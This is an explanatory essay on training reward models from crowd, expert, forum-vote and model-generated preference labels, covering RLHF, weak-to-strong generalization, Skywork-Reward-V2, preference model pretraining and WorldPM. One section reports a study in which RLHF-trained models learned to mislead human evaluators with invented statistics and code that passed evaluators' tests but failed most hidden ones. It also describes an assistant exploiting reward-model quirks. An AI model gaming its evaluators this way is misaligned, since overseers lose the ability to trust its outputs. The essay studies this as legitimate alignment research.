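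An expert stage could correct mistakes that most workers make. In the earlier example of the changing mole, the workers' choices gave the long, reassuring answer a score about 0.85 higher than the short, correct one. If 90% of dermatologists preferred the short answer, its score should be about 2.2 higher than the long one's, so fine-tuning on their comparisons would have to shift the difference by about three points. Ideally, fine-tuning would also correct the scores of answers about chest pain, which the dermatologists never compared. That probably depends on whether the reward model has learned a general tendency to score reassuring answers higher that a few hundred comparisons can reverse.

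### Optimising against the learned score

The crowd's errors can do more damage in a chat assistant than in a skin classifier, because training makes the assistant write more of the bad answers that the reward model overrates.

Bai and colleagues looked for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against the first reward model and scored its answers with the second. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first rose above the second. The assistant had begun to exploit quirks that only the first reward model had. But both halves came from the same pool of workers, so an assistant that exploited the workers' shared errors would have raised both scores.

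*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for shared errors using tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. There were 34 tests on average.

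The researchers trained models with three different rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The second came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments like those in the reading task. The third was for programming, where there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

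Other people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. For programming, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Reward during training | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
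|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more outputs, but the outputs were correct only slightly more often. With the second reward, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of reading questions, which is worse than random guessing because each question had two possible answers. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in its accuracy cannot explain the increase.

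Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Training had made the outputs harder to judge. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

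The first row is the best evidence that the model exploited errors people share. The preferences came from Chatbot Arena's users, but the model misled a separate group of readers on a different task, and error rates rose for 76% of them. A flaw specific to one reward model or a few gullible people would not explain this. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the optimisation method was not the cause.

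The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The readers worked under a tight time limit, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The programming result is also weak evidence about learned reward models, because its reward came from two fixed tests.

These results suggest that fine-tuning a reward model on expert labels once may not be enough. The labels would correct the reward model's errors on the answers the experts saw, but further optimisation could lead the assistant to produce answers that the reward model misjudges in other ways. The developer would need experts to judge the assistant's new answers after training, both to correct the reward model and to check whether the answers have improved along with their approval ratings.

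### What a careful judgement costs

OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons because more labels per comparison would have been too expensive. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. The known answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. If each person took 15 minutes, one known answer required 45 to 75 minutes of work, the same amount as 15 to 25 of the three-minute judgements.

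Pooling the quick judgements would be a poor substitute for the careful label. Before the model trained on judgements of similar answers, readers were right about 57% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the majority of 15 readers would be right about 71% of the time. After training, each reader was right only 41.5% of the time, and under the same assumptions the majority of 15 would be right about 25% of the time. Adding quick labels then makes the result worse, and the careful label is better value at almost any plausible price.

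This comparison favours experts because the questions have definite answers and the model had learned to mislead. A quick preference may be as good as a slow one when the request is to make an email friendlier. A fair comparison would spend the same amount of money on crowd labels as on expert labels, train a reward model on each set, and score both models against new expert judgements on a range of tasks.

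The MultiPref dataset has suitable labels for testing this. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field. A developer could train one reward model on as many crowd labels as the budget allows. With the same budget, the developer could train another on fewer crowd labels and fine-tune it on some expert ones, then test both models on experts' judgements of other pairs. The results on news text suggest that which model does better could depend on the number of expert labels.

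MultiPref's official overall label is a majority vote of all the annotators, so an expert's vote counts no more than a crowd worker's. If both experts prefer one answer and both crowd workers prefer the other, the vote is tied. *ResponseRank* ignores tied preferences in training and testing, so it probably drops these pairs, even though they would best show whether the expert labels were worth buying.

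*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) divides the work by subject instead. Specialists judged answers about science and engineering, answers about programming, and answers in languages other than English. These make up 54% of its 40,476 comparisons. Experts therefore label the material on which ordinary workers are most likely to make the same mistakes. But because the annotators also differ between subjects, a difference in results could come from either the material or the annotators.

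Annotators for the multilingual part of the dataset more often called an answer only "slightly better", while those for the other parts gave stronger verdicts. The researchers think this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators. So two groups can use the same scale differently for reasons unrelated to expertise.

### A strong model trained on weak labels

A capable model might learn what its labellers were trying to judge without learning all their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the crowd. They trained it on human preferences, used it to label new comparisons, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model directly on human preferences, to see how well it could do with better labels. If the small model supplies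 the labels, the share of the gap that the large model recovers is

$$\frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with human labels} - \text{small model}}$$

Suppose the small model predicts 60% of human choices, and the large one predicts 70% after training on human labels. If the large model predicts 61% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 10% of the gap.

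For reward models, Burns and colleagues usually recovered roughly 10% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, and almost never more than 20%. On ordinary language tasks such as sentiment classification, the largest models often recovered more than half. A method that reinforced the large model's own confident predictions raised the typical share on those tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the models differed most. The researchers did not establish why reward modelling was so much harder.

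The large models learned some of the small models' mistakes. When the large model was much bigger than the small one, the reward model's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues recovered about 30% to 40% of the performance gap by first training the large model on the text of the answers, without the preferences, and then stopping training on the preferences when accuracy on the human labels was highest. They describe stopping this way as cheating, since it needs the labels that are supposed to be missing. A developer with a small set of expert labels could legitimately use them to decide when to stop, much as Krause and colleagues used their adjudicated photographs to choose settings.

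On some of the language tasks, they also tried training on weak labels first and then on correct labels. In the second stage, they trained only a simple classifier on the model's internal features.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier on correct labels | 72% |
| Weak labels for the whole model, then simple classifier on correct labels | 78% |
| Correct labels for the whole model | 82% |

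The weak labels improved the features enough to close 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. This supports two-stage training when the developer can run only a light final stage. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels still did best, and the experiment did not include reward models.

Later theory helps explain the overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a strong model can perform when trained on a weak model's labels, and supports them with experiments on language models. It concludes that the weak model must be reasonably accurate and that too much training makes the strong model copy the weak model's errors. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree.

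Small models may not be a good stand-in for people. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model learns from human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their results could therefore be too optimistic. In the reward-modelling test, the "correct" labels were human preferences from OpenAI's data for ChatGPT, so recovering the whole gap would only have shown that the model could predict those preferences.

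### A small verified set and millions of automatic labels

By 2025 some developers had replaced most crowd workers with language models and kept people for checking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs of answers, most of which had existing labels of uncertain quality, and used a much smaller verified set to decide which pairs needed attention.

1. Annotators check a varied set of pairs under a strict protocol. They have to use a search engine for factual claims, and for code they have a language model run it. They may consult language models but must make the final judgement themselves.
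2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and test it on the verified pairs.
3. For each verified pair, the system retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieves more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The system combines their answers.
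5. The researchers repeat the procedure, eight times in all, which produces about a million labelled pairs.

In step 3, if *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the verified choice, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs. One that it gets right with 60% probability brings in four, and one with 90% brings in one.

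Chen and colleagues relabelled the items whose labels a model predicted least well. This method misses errors shared by many workers when the model has learned them too. Liu and colleagues compare the model's predictions with verified labels, which reveals such an error as long as the verified set contains examples of it.

The second part extends the labelling to tens of millions more pairs without further human work. If the reward model assigns high confidence to a pair's existing label, the system keeps the pair without relabelling it. Another reward model, trained only on verified labels, also helps select pairs. The process left 26 million pairs for training. If the original label and the first reward model are wrong in the same way, the mistake could still survive, and nobody is likely to notice it among so many pairs.

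One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues report that removing parts of the procedure confirmed the value of both the human annotation and the guidance it gave to the language models. They also warn against trusting a single benchmark, because among earlier reward models, a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the standard one, did not reliably come with higher scores on the others.

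If reward models already judge better than ordinary crowd workers, a carefully labelled set becomes more valuable and another large batch of crowd labels less so. Gehrmann (2025) writes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that existing reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. This claim is one sentence in a position paper, which cites three earlier papers for it. Anthropic's 2022 results also suggest that reward models can outperform people. On comparisons that its researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while people in another laboratory's test averaged 75%. But the model's confident mistakes on this test were the fluent falsehoods described above, so its higher average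 did not make it a safe replacement for someone who checks facts.

Gehrmann's experiment shows that AI judges can agree closely without being accurate. Several language models judged whether an article supported a summary, and matched the human ratings only 70% to 74% of the time. A specialised model trained on such ratings did better. Two of the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Noise in the human ratings may account for some of the models' apparent mistakes.

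Crowd preferences have not disappeared, and chatbot users now supply some of them. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that people are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have little reason to choose carefully. They propose to draw the two answers from different models and see how often each user prefers the stronger one. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

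$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ is 70%. A user who chooses the stronger model 68% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.9. A user who chooses it 52% of the time has an estimate of 0.1 and is probably clicking almost at random. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models.

Users' choices alone can't determine both μ and how attentive the users are. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or barely attentive with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts, so calibrating even a very large crowd takes few expert labels. The filter removes random clicking but not errors that users share. A user who always picks the more polished answer will look attentive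 if the stronger model writes more polished answers, while a careful user with unusual needs may look careless.

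## Forum votes before human feedback: Anthropic's 2021 experiment

Users of question-and-answer sites have judged one another's answers for years without pay from developers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether training a reward model on millions of these judgements first would reduce the number of careful comparisons it needed later. They had already had poor results from Mechanical Turk workers, who chatted with two of Anthropic's language models at once and preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only about 55% of the time. The researchers attributed this narrow margin to the workers' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the models being nearly equal, so comparing better models would probably require better-trained, more expensive people.

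Their procedure, preference model pretraining, adds a stage in the middle of a reward model's usual training.

1. The model learns to predict text, in this case 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books.
2. It learns to score texts from millions of public pairs, each with a better and a worse text.
3. The developer fine-tunes it on thousands or tens of thousands of pairs for the task at hand.

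### From votes to pairs

Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score based on its upvotes:

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the questioner accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anthropic's researchers gave any answer with a negative vote total a score of −1. For each question, they then picked two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as better.

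Suppose someone asks whether a changing mole needs a doctor. A long, reassuring answer has 40 upvotes, which gives it a score of 5, and a short answer that says to see a doctor has 12, which gives it a score of 4. The two answers form a pair in which the reassuring one is labeled as better. If the questioner accepts the short answer, it gains a point, and the two form no pair because both score 5. Because the score is logarithmic, an answer needs roughly twice as many votes to gain a point. Rounding also excludes many pairs with similar vote counts by giving both answers the same score.

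On Reddit, a large discussion site, the researchers compared two comments under the same post and treated the one with more upvotes as better, even if the difference was a single vote. They used a hand-picked list of forums where they expected good discussions. For Wikipedia, they used edits instead of votes. When an editor undid suspected vandalism, they treated the restored text as better than the vandalised text.

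This produced 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.4 million from Wikipedia and 1.1 million from Reddit. The researchers trained models on each source separately and on a mixture of all three.

### What else a vote records

An answer can also collect votes because a well-known user wrote it, because it appears at the top of the page or because it already has many votes. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) measured these three effects on Stack Exchange. Simply comparing early and late votes would be misleading, because a good answer attracts both even if nobody looks at the running total. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding something that affects votes only by changing a signal voters see, such as the running total.

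Compared with this method, an ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. These estimates are reliable only if the instruments are valid, which depends partly on assumptions the researchers could argue for but not test.

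Such effects are shared errors. Later voters all see the same badge and running total, so collecting more votes doesn't cancel the bias. Dev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which players of an online game judged 400 pairs of images without seeing any scores. The images' Reddit scores did not predict the players' preferences very well.

Timing matters too, because an early comment has longer to collect votes. Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset, a later collection of 385,000 Reddit preferences, is designed to correct for this by using a pair only if the comment with the higher score came later. Anthropic's Reddit rule compared upvotes alone, so some of its "better" comments may simply have been early. The Stanford rule doesn't remove the influence of visible scores, and the dataset's creators warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Most comments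 cite no sources. (They mention AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations, as an exception.)

### Seven tests without an expert panel

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on seven tasks and tested them on held-out items from each. Five of the tasks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral tests.

| Test | What the model judges | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries is better | Ranked |
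| HellaSwag | Which ending best fits a described event | Ranked |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Ranked |
| Commonsense Morality | Whether an action is acceptable | Binary |
| Deontology | Whether a claim about a duty or permission is reasonable | Binary |
| Justice | Whether a claim about fairness or desert is reasonable | Binary |
| Virtue | Whether a character shows a given trait | Binary |

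The paper mentions paid judges only for the summaries, which "trained human workers" had ranked. These rankings are the closest of the seven to expert labels, though the workers were trained for the task and were not specialists in a recognised field. Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong endings. Commonsense Morality overlaps with a Reddit forum where users decide whether someone behaved badly, so the researchers left that forum out of the pretraining data.

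None of the seven datasets is strictly a set of expert labels. The experiment therefore shows whether forum votes help a model learn a more specific set of judgements. Two-stage training can't work unless they do, but this doesn't show that the model would learn an expert's judgement.

### Larger models gained more

The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the forum stage clearly raised average accuracy in models above roughly 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. The 1-billion threshold is approximate because only three models were above it and the next largest had 810 million parameters.

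The benefit did not depend on the pretraining data resembling the final task. This is consistent with the Stanford researchers' warning that a model trained on votes about cooking will predict votes about cars poorly, because they were describing a model used on a new subject without fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on each new task first. Pretraining on votes seems to make new preferences easier to learn, but not to remove the need for labels on the new task.

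A model's accuracy at predicting votes was also an imperfect guide to how well it would transfer. The largest model did not fit the smaller models' trend in predicting held-out forum preferences, and the researchers suggest that it may have had too little data or poor training settings. It still transferred significantly better than the smaller models.

The votes needed help from a second training task. During the forum stage, the model also learned to predict the text of the better answer, so the total loss was

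$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

A model trained with only the preference loss beat one that had skipped the forum stage when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but fell behind it when there were more. Using only the text loss made almost no difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that preferences alone teach a model trivial features, such as answer length or how often certain words appear, and that predicting text forces it to learn more about the content.

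Part of the gain at 500 pairs may have come from the forum stage teaching the model how to produce a score. The researchers fine-tuned on batches of 32 pairs at a hundredth of the learning rate used in language pretraining, so one pass through 500 pairs took about 16 small updates. A model that had skipped the forum stage also had to learn how to produce a score during those updates. But if this were the whole explanation, the small models should have benefited from the forum stage too.

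The ETHICS results also need careful interpretation because Justice, Deontology and Virtue give a model credit only if it judges every item in a group correctly. If a group has four items and the model's errors are independent, raising its accuracy on single items from 80% to 85% raises the share of groups it gets entirely right from 41% to 52%. An average over all seven tests mixes such gains with ordinary ones. Some of the forums were also related to ethics, since the Reddit list included philosophy, relationship advice and a forum where people try to change one another's views.

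### Good and bad labels instead of rankings

Votes put answers in order, so the obvious approach is to train the model to reproduce that order. Askell and colleagues got better results by turning each ranked pair into two binary ones. If *A* has the higher score and *B* the lower, then

$$A > B \quad \longrightarrow \quad \text{GOOD:}A > \text{BAD:}A \quad \text{and} \quad \text{BAD:}B > \text{GOOD:}B$$

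For the question about the mole, the model should score the reassuring answer higher when it is labelled "good" than when it is labelled "bad". It should score the answer that recommends a doctor higher when it is labelled "bad". The model learns which label fits each answer, without comparing the two answers directly. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between an answer's two scores into the probability that it is good.

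After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models with binary pretraining were on average about 5 points more accurate than models with ranked pretraining. After 5,000 pairs, they were about 2 points more accurate. Results varied a lot between tests. Binary pretraining's advantage surprised some of the researchers, because reward models are meant to rank answers.

Their explanation is that a model may have to unlearn a ranking. Suppose ranked pretraining has taught the model to score the reassuring answer one point above the other. If dermatologists prefer the other answer, fine-tuning first has to undo that one-point gap. Binary pretraining doesn't teach the model to score either answer without a label, so there may be less to undo. But the model could still have learned to associate reassurance with "good".

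The researchers tested this explanation with artificial data. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and trained models to tell which of two symbols came first. They first pretrained some of the models on copies of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random pairs of symbols swapped. They pretrained another model on binary labels, which marked the first half of the original order "good" and the second half "bad".

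More swaps made the original order harder to learn, and beyond a certain point pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The binary labels helped about as much as a moderately scrambled order. These results support the claim that learning a sufficiently different ranking can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that binary labels avoid the problem, because the researchers took those labels from the correct order. On a forum, rankings and binary labels come from the same votes, including any that are wrong for the new task. A closer test would have scrambled the order before dividing it into halves to make the binary labels.

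Binary pretraining may also have helped because it resembled the tests. Four of the seven tests were binary, and the researchers turned them into comparisons between two copies of the same text with different labels, such as "true" and "false". That resemblance can't explain the result with symbols, because the final task there had no labels.

Developers can also avoid unlearning by choosing public preferences that already resemble the target. *LRHP* (2024) describes pretraining a reward model on selected preference data, then fine-tuning it on a limited amount of data for the specific preference. The aim is for the model to start with the right preferences and need fewer new labels.

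### Bad examples written by a model

People had written both texts in all of these pairs. Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment with one written by a language model of about 3 billion parameters, which they had trained to imitate the better comments. Such pairs are easy to produce because a developer can match almost any good human text with model-written text on the same subject.

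Pretraining on them transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, while the results on ETHICS were mixed. The researchers suspect this is because models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong endings and many of the summaries, but none of the ETHICS text. The reward model may therefore have learned partly to recognise machine writing. That would be of little use when training a chat assistant, since a model writes all the answers the reward model compares.

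### The forum stage in Anthropic's assistant

Bai and colleagues trained every reward model for Anthropic's 2022 assistant on a mixture of data from the same three sources in the forum stage, then fine-tuned it on workers' comparisons. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was a tenth of the language-pretraining rate in the forum stage and a hundredth in fine-tuning. Smaller updates make fine-tuning less likely to erase what the model has already learned. The researchers went through the data only once in each stage to limit overfitting.

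They had about 160,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, more than thirty times the 5,000 pairs at which the benefit had already shrunk in 2021. All their reward models had gone through the forum stage, so the reported accuracies don't show whether that stage still helped. The 2021 results are more relevant to a developer who can afford only a few hundred comparisons from dermatologists.

The evidence is incomplete even for that developer, because Askell and colleagues drew their test items from the same datasets as their fine-tuning pairs. For the summaries, they shuffled one collection and split it into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. ETHICS also has harder test sets, but these belong to the same collection. The tests therefore do not show whether the forum stage still helps once an assistant in training writes answers unlike any in the comparisons.

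### Vote counts as a measure of confidence

Anthropic's Reddit rule treated a comment that won by one vote the same as one that won by a hundred. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, instead use the counts to estimate how likely people are to prefer the first answer. If the answers have *v*₁ and *v*₂ votes, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The constant *c* controls how many votes it takes to move the estimate away from 50%. Cho and colleagues set *c* to 1, which amounts to assuming that all probabilities are equally likely before anyone votes. The formula gives the average of the probabilities that remain plausible after counting the votes.

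The table shows the results of applying this formula and the earlier rules to three pairs of vote counts. The Stanford researchers suggest keeping only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. For cooking questions, using this filter and limiting each post to five pairs improved accuracy on the closer test pairs.

| Votes | Anthropic's Reddit rule | Anthropic's Stack Exchange rule | Stanford's filter | Estimate by Cho and colleagues |
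|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | First is better | First is better | Keep | 91% |
| 14 and 9 | First is better | First is better | Drop | 60% |
| 15 and 14 | First is better | No pair | Drop | 52% |

With ordinary labels, training can widen the gap between two scores indefinitely, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. If the target is an estimated probability instead, the loss is lowest at a particular gap, which is about 2.32, 0.41 and 0.06 for the three pairs in the table.

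Cho and colleagues tested the idea on the Stanford data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before preference training. The method in the middle row assumes that every label has the same chance of error, set here at 30%.

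| Training | 2.8 billion parameters: Reddit questions | 2.8 billion: other requests | 7 billion: Reddit questions | 7 billion: other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Same doubt about every label | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Doubt based on vote counts | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

Ordinary training made the larger model worse than before. Using vote counts fixed this, but on other requests constant doubt achieved 19 of the 23 points of improvement. With the smaller model, constant doubt did harm, and using vote counts beat ordinary training by about a point or less, which is within the reported uncertainty. Basing the doubt on votes was the best of the three methods in every column, but it never beat the next best by more than 3.5 points.

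The formula treats the votes as independent choices between the two answers, but people on Reddit vote on each comment separately and can see its score. If their votes were as correlated as the workers' labels in the skin example, 110 votes would carry about as much information as five independent ones. The estimate for 101 votes against 9 would then fall from 91% to about 80%, and more votes in the same proportion would hardly raise it.

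Vote counts also can't correct a preference for the wrong answer. Cho and colleagues give the example of a Reddit question about why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A comment that told the reader to look up a picture of how nerves are distributed scored 21, while one that explained how wet hair slows the change in temperature scored 9. The researchers consider the first comment engaging but unclear. Ordinary training would treat it as certainly better. Their formula gives it a 69% chance of being better, so the model still learns to prefer it, but less strongly.

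## Fifteen million forum votes: Alibaba's 2025 experiment

Anthropic's 2021 experiment used about 8 million public pairs and drew its test items from the same datasets as its fine-tuning pairs. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University published a larger version with broader tests. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers they collected from Stack Exchange, and called the result WorldPM, for "World Preference Modeling". They mainly wanted to know whether reward models keep improving with more votes, as language models do with more text.

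They subtracted each answer's downvotes from its upvotes, added one if the questioner had accepted it, and labelled the answer with the higher total as better, even if it led by only one point. They trained each model for one pass through the pairs. The paper says that this follows Anthropic's binary approach, but the loss it describes compares the scores of two answers, which Askell and colleagues called ranked training, so the experiment is not a second test of "good" and "bad" labels.

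### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

Before the main run, Wang and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and another on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table shows how often each model, without any fine-tuning, chose the better answer in five sets of tests. ArmoRM is an existing reward model of similar size.

| Test | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
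|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Questions with known answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB (labelled mainly by GPT-4) | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Training on Stack Exchange votes gave the best results on every test, so the main run used only those. A model trained only on the site's mathematics votes predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's users as well as one trained on votes from the whole site. Shared subject matter can't explain that result, because it was for ordinary chatbot conversations, though some of the other tests do include mathematics problems. Models trained only on votes about programming, or only on votes about the remaining subjects, also had similar scores.

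The researchers conclude that human preferences transfer across subjects. Alternatively, the language model may already have been able to distinguish careful answers from careless ones, and training on the votes mainly taught it to express this as a score. Votes on mathematics answers would then work as well as votes on any other subject, provided that voters rewarded careful answers. Reddit's voters may reward them less consistently, which would explain why their votes transferred worst to the choices of Arena users.

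Pairs with larger vote margins were not consistently more useful. Pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by 11 or more for predicting Arena users' choices (63.1% and 62.5%). They were worse for RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) and better for RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). Cho and colleagues' method, which treats large margins as more reliable, would have helped little here, although they tested it on Reddit.

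### Are the unpopular votes noise?

Wang and colleagues also used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to filter the votes, discarding every pair in which the model scored the answer with fewer votes higher. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for the Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. The researchers think Stack Exchange's stricter moderation had already removed most of the poor material.

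The researchers then trained models only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs. On questions with known answers, these models chose correctly about 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing their choices would have made them right about 64% of the time, as often as the models trained on the pairs that the filter kept. The researchers argue that the discarded votes therefore contain real preferences that point the other way, and that developers should not treat them as noise.

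However, random votes would produce the same result. If voters had flipped coins, the filter would discard exactly those pairs in which the coin contradicted the reward model. Every discarded label would then be the reverse of the reward model's judgement, and a model trained on those labels would learn to reverse that judgement too. The test therefore can't distinguish noise from a minority with different tastes. It does give a reason to be careful with such filters, since they keep only the pairs that match the filtering model's preferences, including any that are wrong.

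### Three patterns as the votes increased

In the main run, Wang and colleagues measured each model's loss on tests made by others as the model trained on more votes. They looked for a power law, in which every doubling of the training data reduces the loss by the same proportion. If a doubling cut the loss by 5%, for example, sixteen times as much data would cut it by about 19%.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Result with more votes |
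|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Reject answers with inserted factual errors, and polished answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell for all three sizes |
| Known answers | Pick the correct answer to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects | Loss fell on all six tests for the 72B model, on two for the 7B model and on none for the 1.5B model |
| Subjective preferences | Predict the choices of Arena users, paid annotators or GPT-4 | Loss levelled off or rose for all three sizes |

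The first pattern is encouraging for training an assistant against a reward model. Anthropic's 2022 reward model scored a fluent falsehood above an honest admission of ignorance, and the new results suggest that more votes can reduce this kind of mistake. But the flaws tested here were chosen in advance, and an assistant's answers keep changing during training, so they may develop flaws that weren't tested.

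The second pattern depends strongly on model size. On harder tests, such as graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's loss rose with more votes while the 72B model's fell. Votes for a correct proof are probably useful only to a model that can follow the proof well enough to pick up on what voters valued in it. Smaller models may learn some other feature of the popular answers.

The loss can rise without the model making worse choices. Suppose a model scores one answer 1 point above another and the labeller prefers the second. The loss on that pair is 1.31. If further training widens the gap to 3 points, the loss rises to 3.05, even though the model's choice is the same. The loss can also be high because the label is wrong. In one Arena comparison, the task was to prove or disprove that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. This is false, since 2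 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred a "proof" that it was true. WorldPM scored the correct answer 2.6 points higher, which gives a loss of about 2.67. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such labels are.

The 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly after 12.6 million pairs, which Alibaba's researchers call "a moment of epiphany". They suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but a single drop in one training run is weak evidence for that.

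### Who HelpSteer2's "experts" were

The three subjective tests used labels from different sources. Wang and colleagues describe the Chatbot Arena labels as crowdsourced and those from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, as expert annotations. But HelpSteer2's labels were not expert labels in the sense that the dermatologists' were, so the third pattern is not evidence that crowd votes fail to scale towards expert judgement.

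For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA hired about 1,000 people in the United States through Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. The screening largely followed that of an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), whose annotators took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. The *HelpSteer2* annotators were trained crowd workers, and the selection did not require specialist knowledge of the subjects they judged. NVIDIA removed prompts containing code because the annotators lacked programming expertise.

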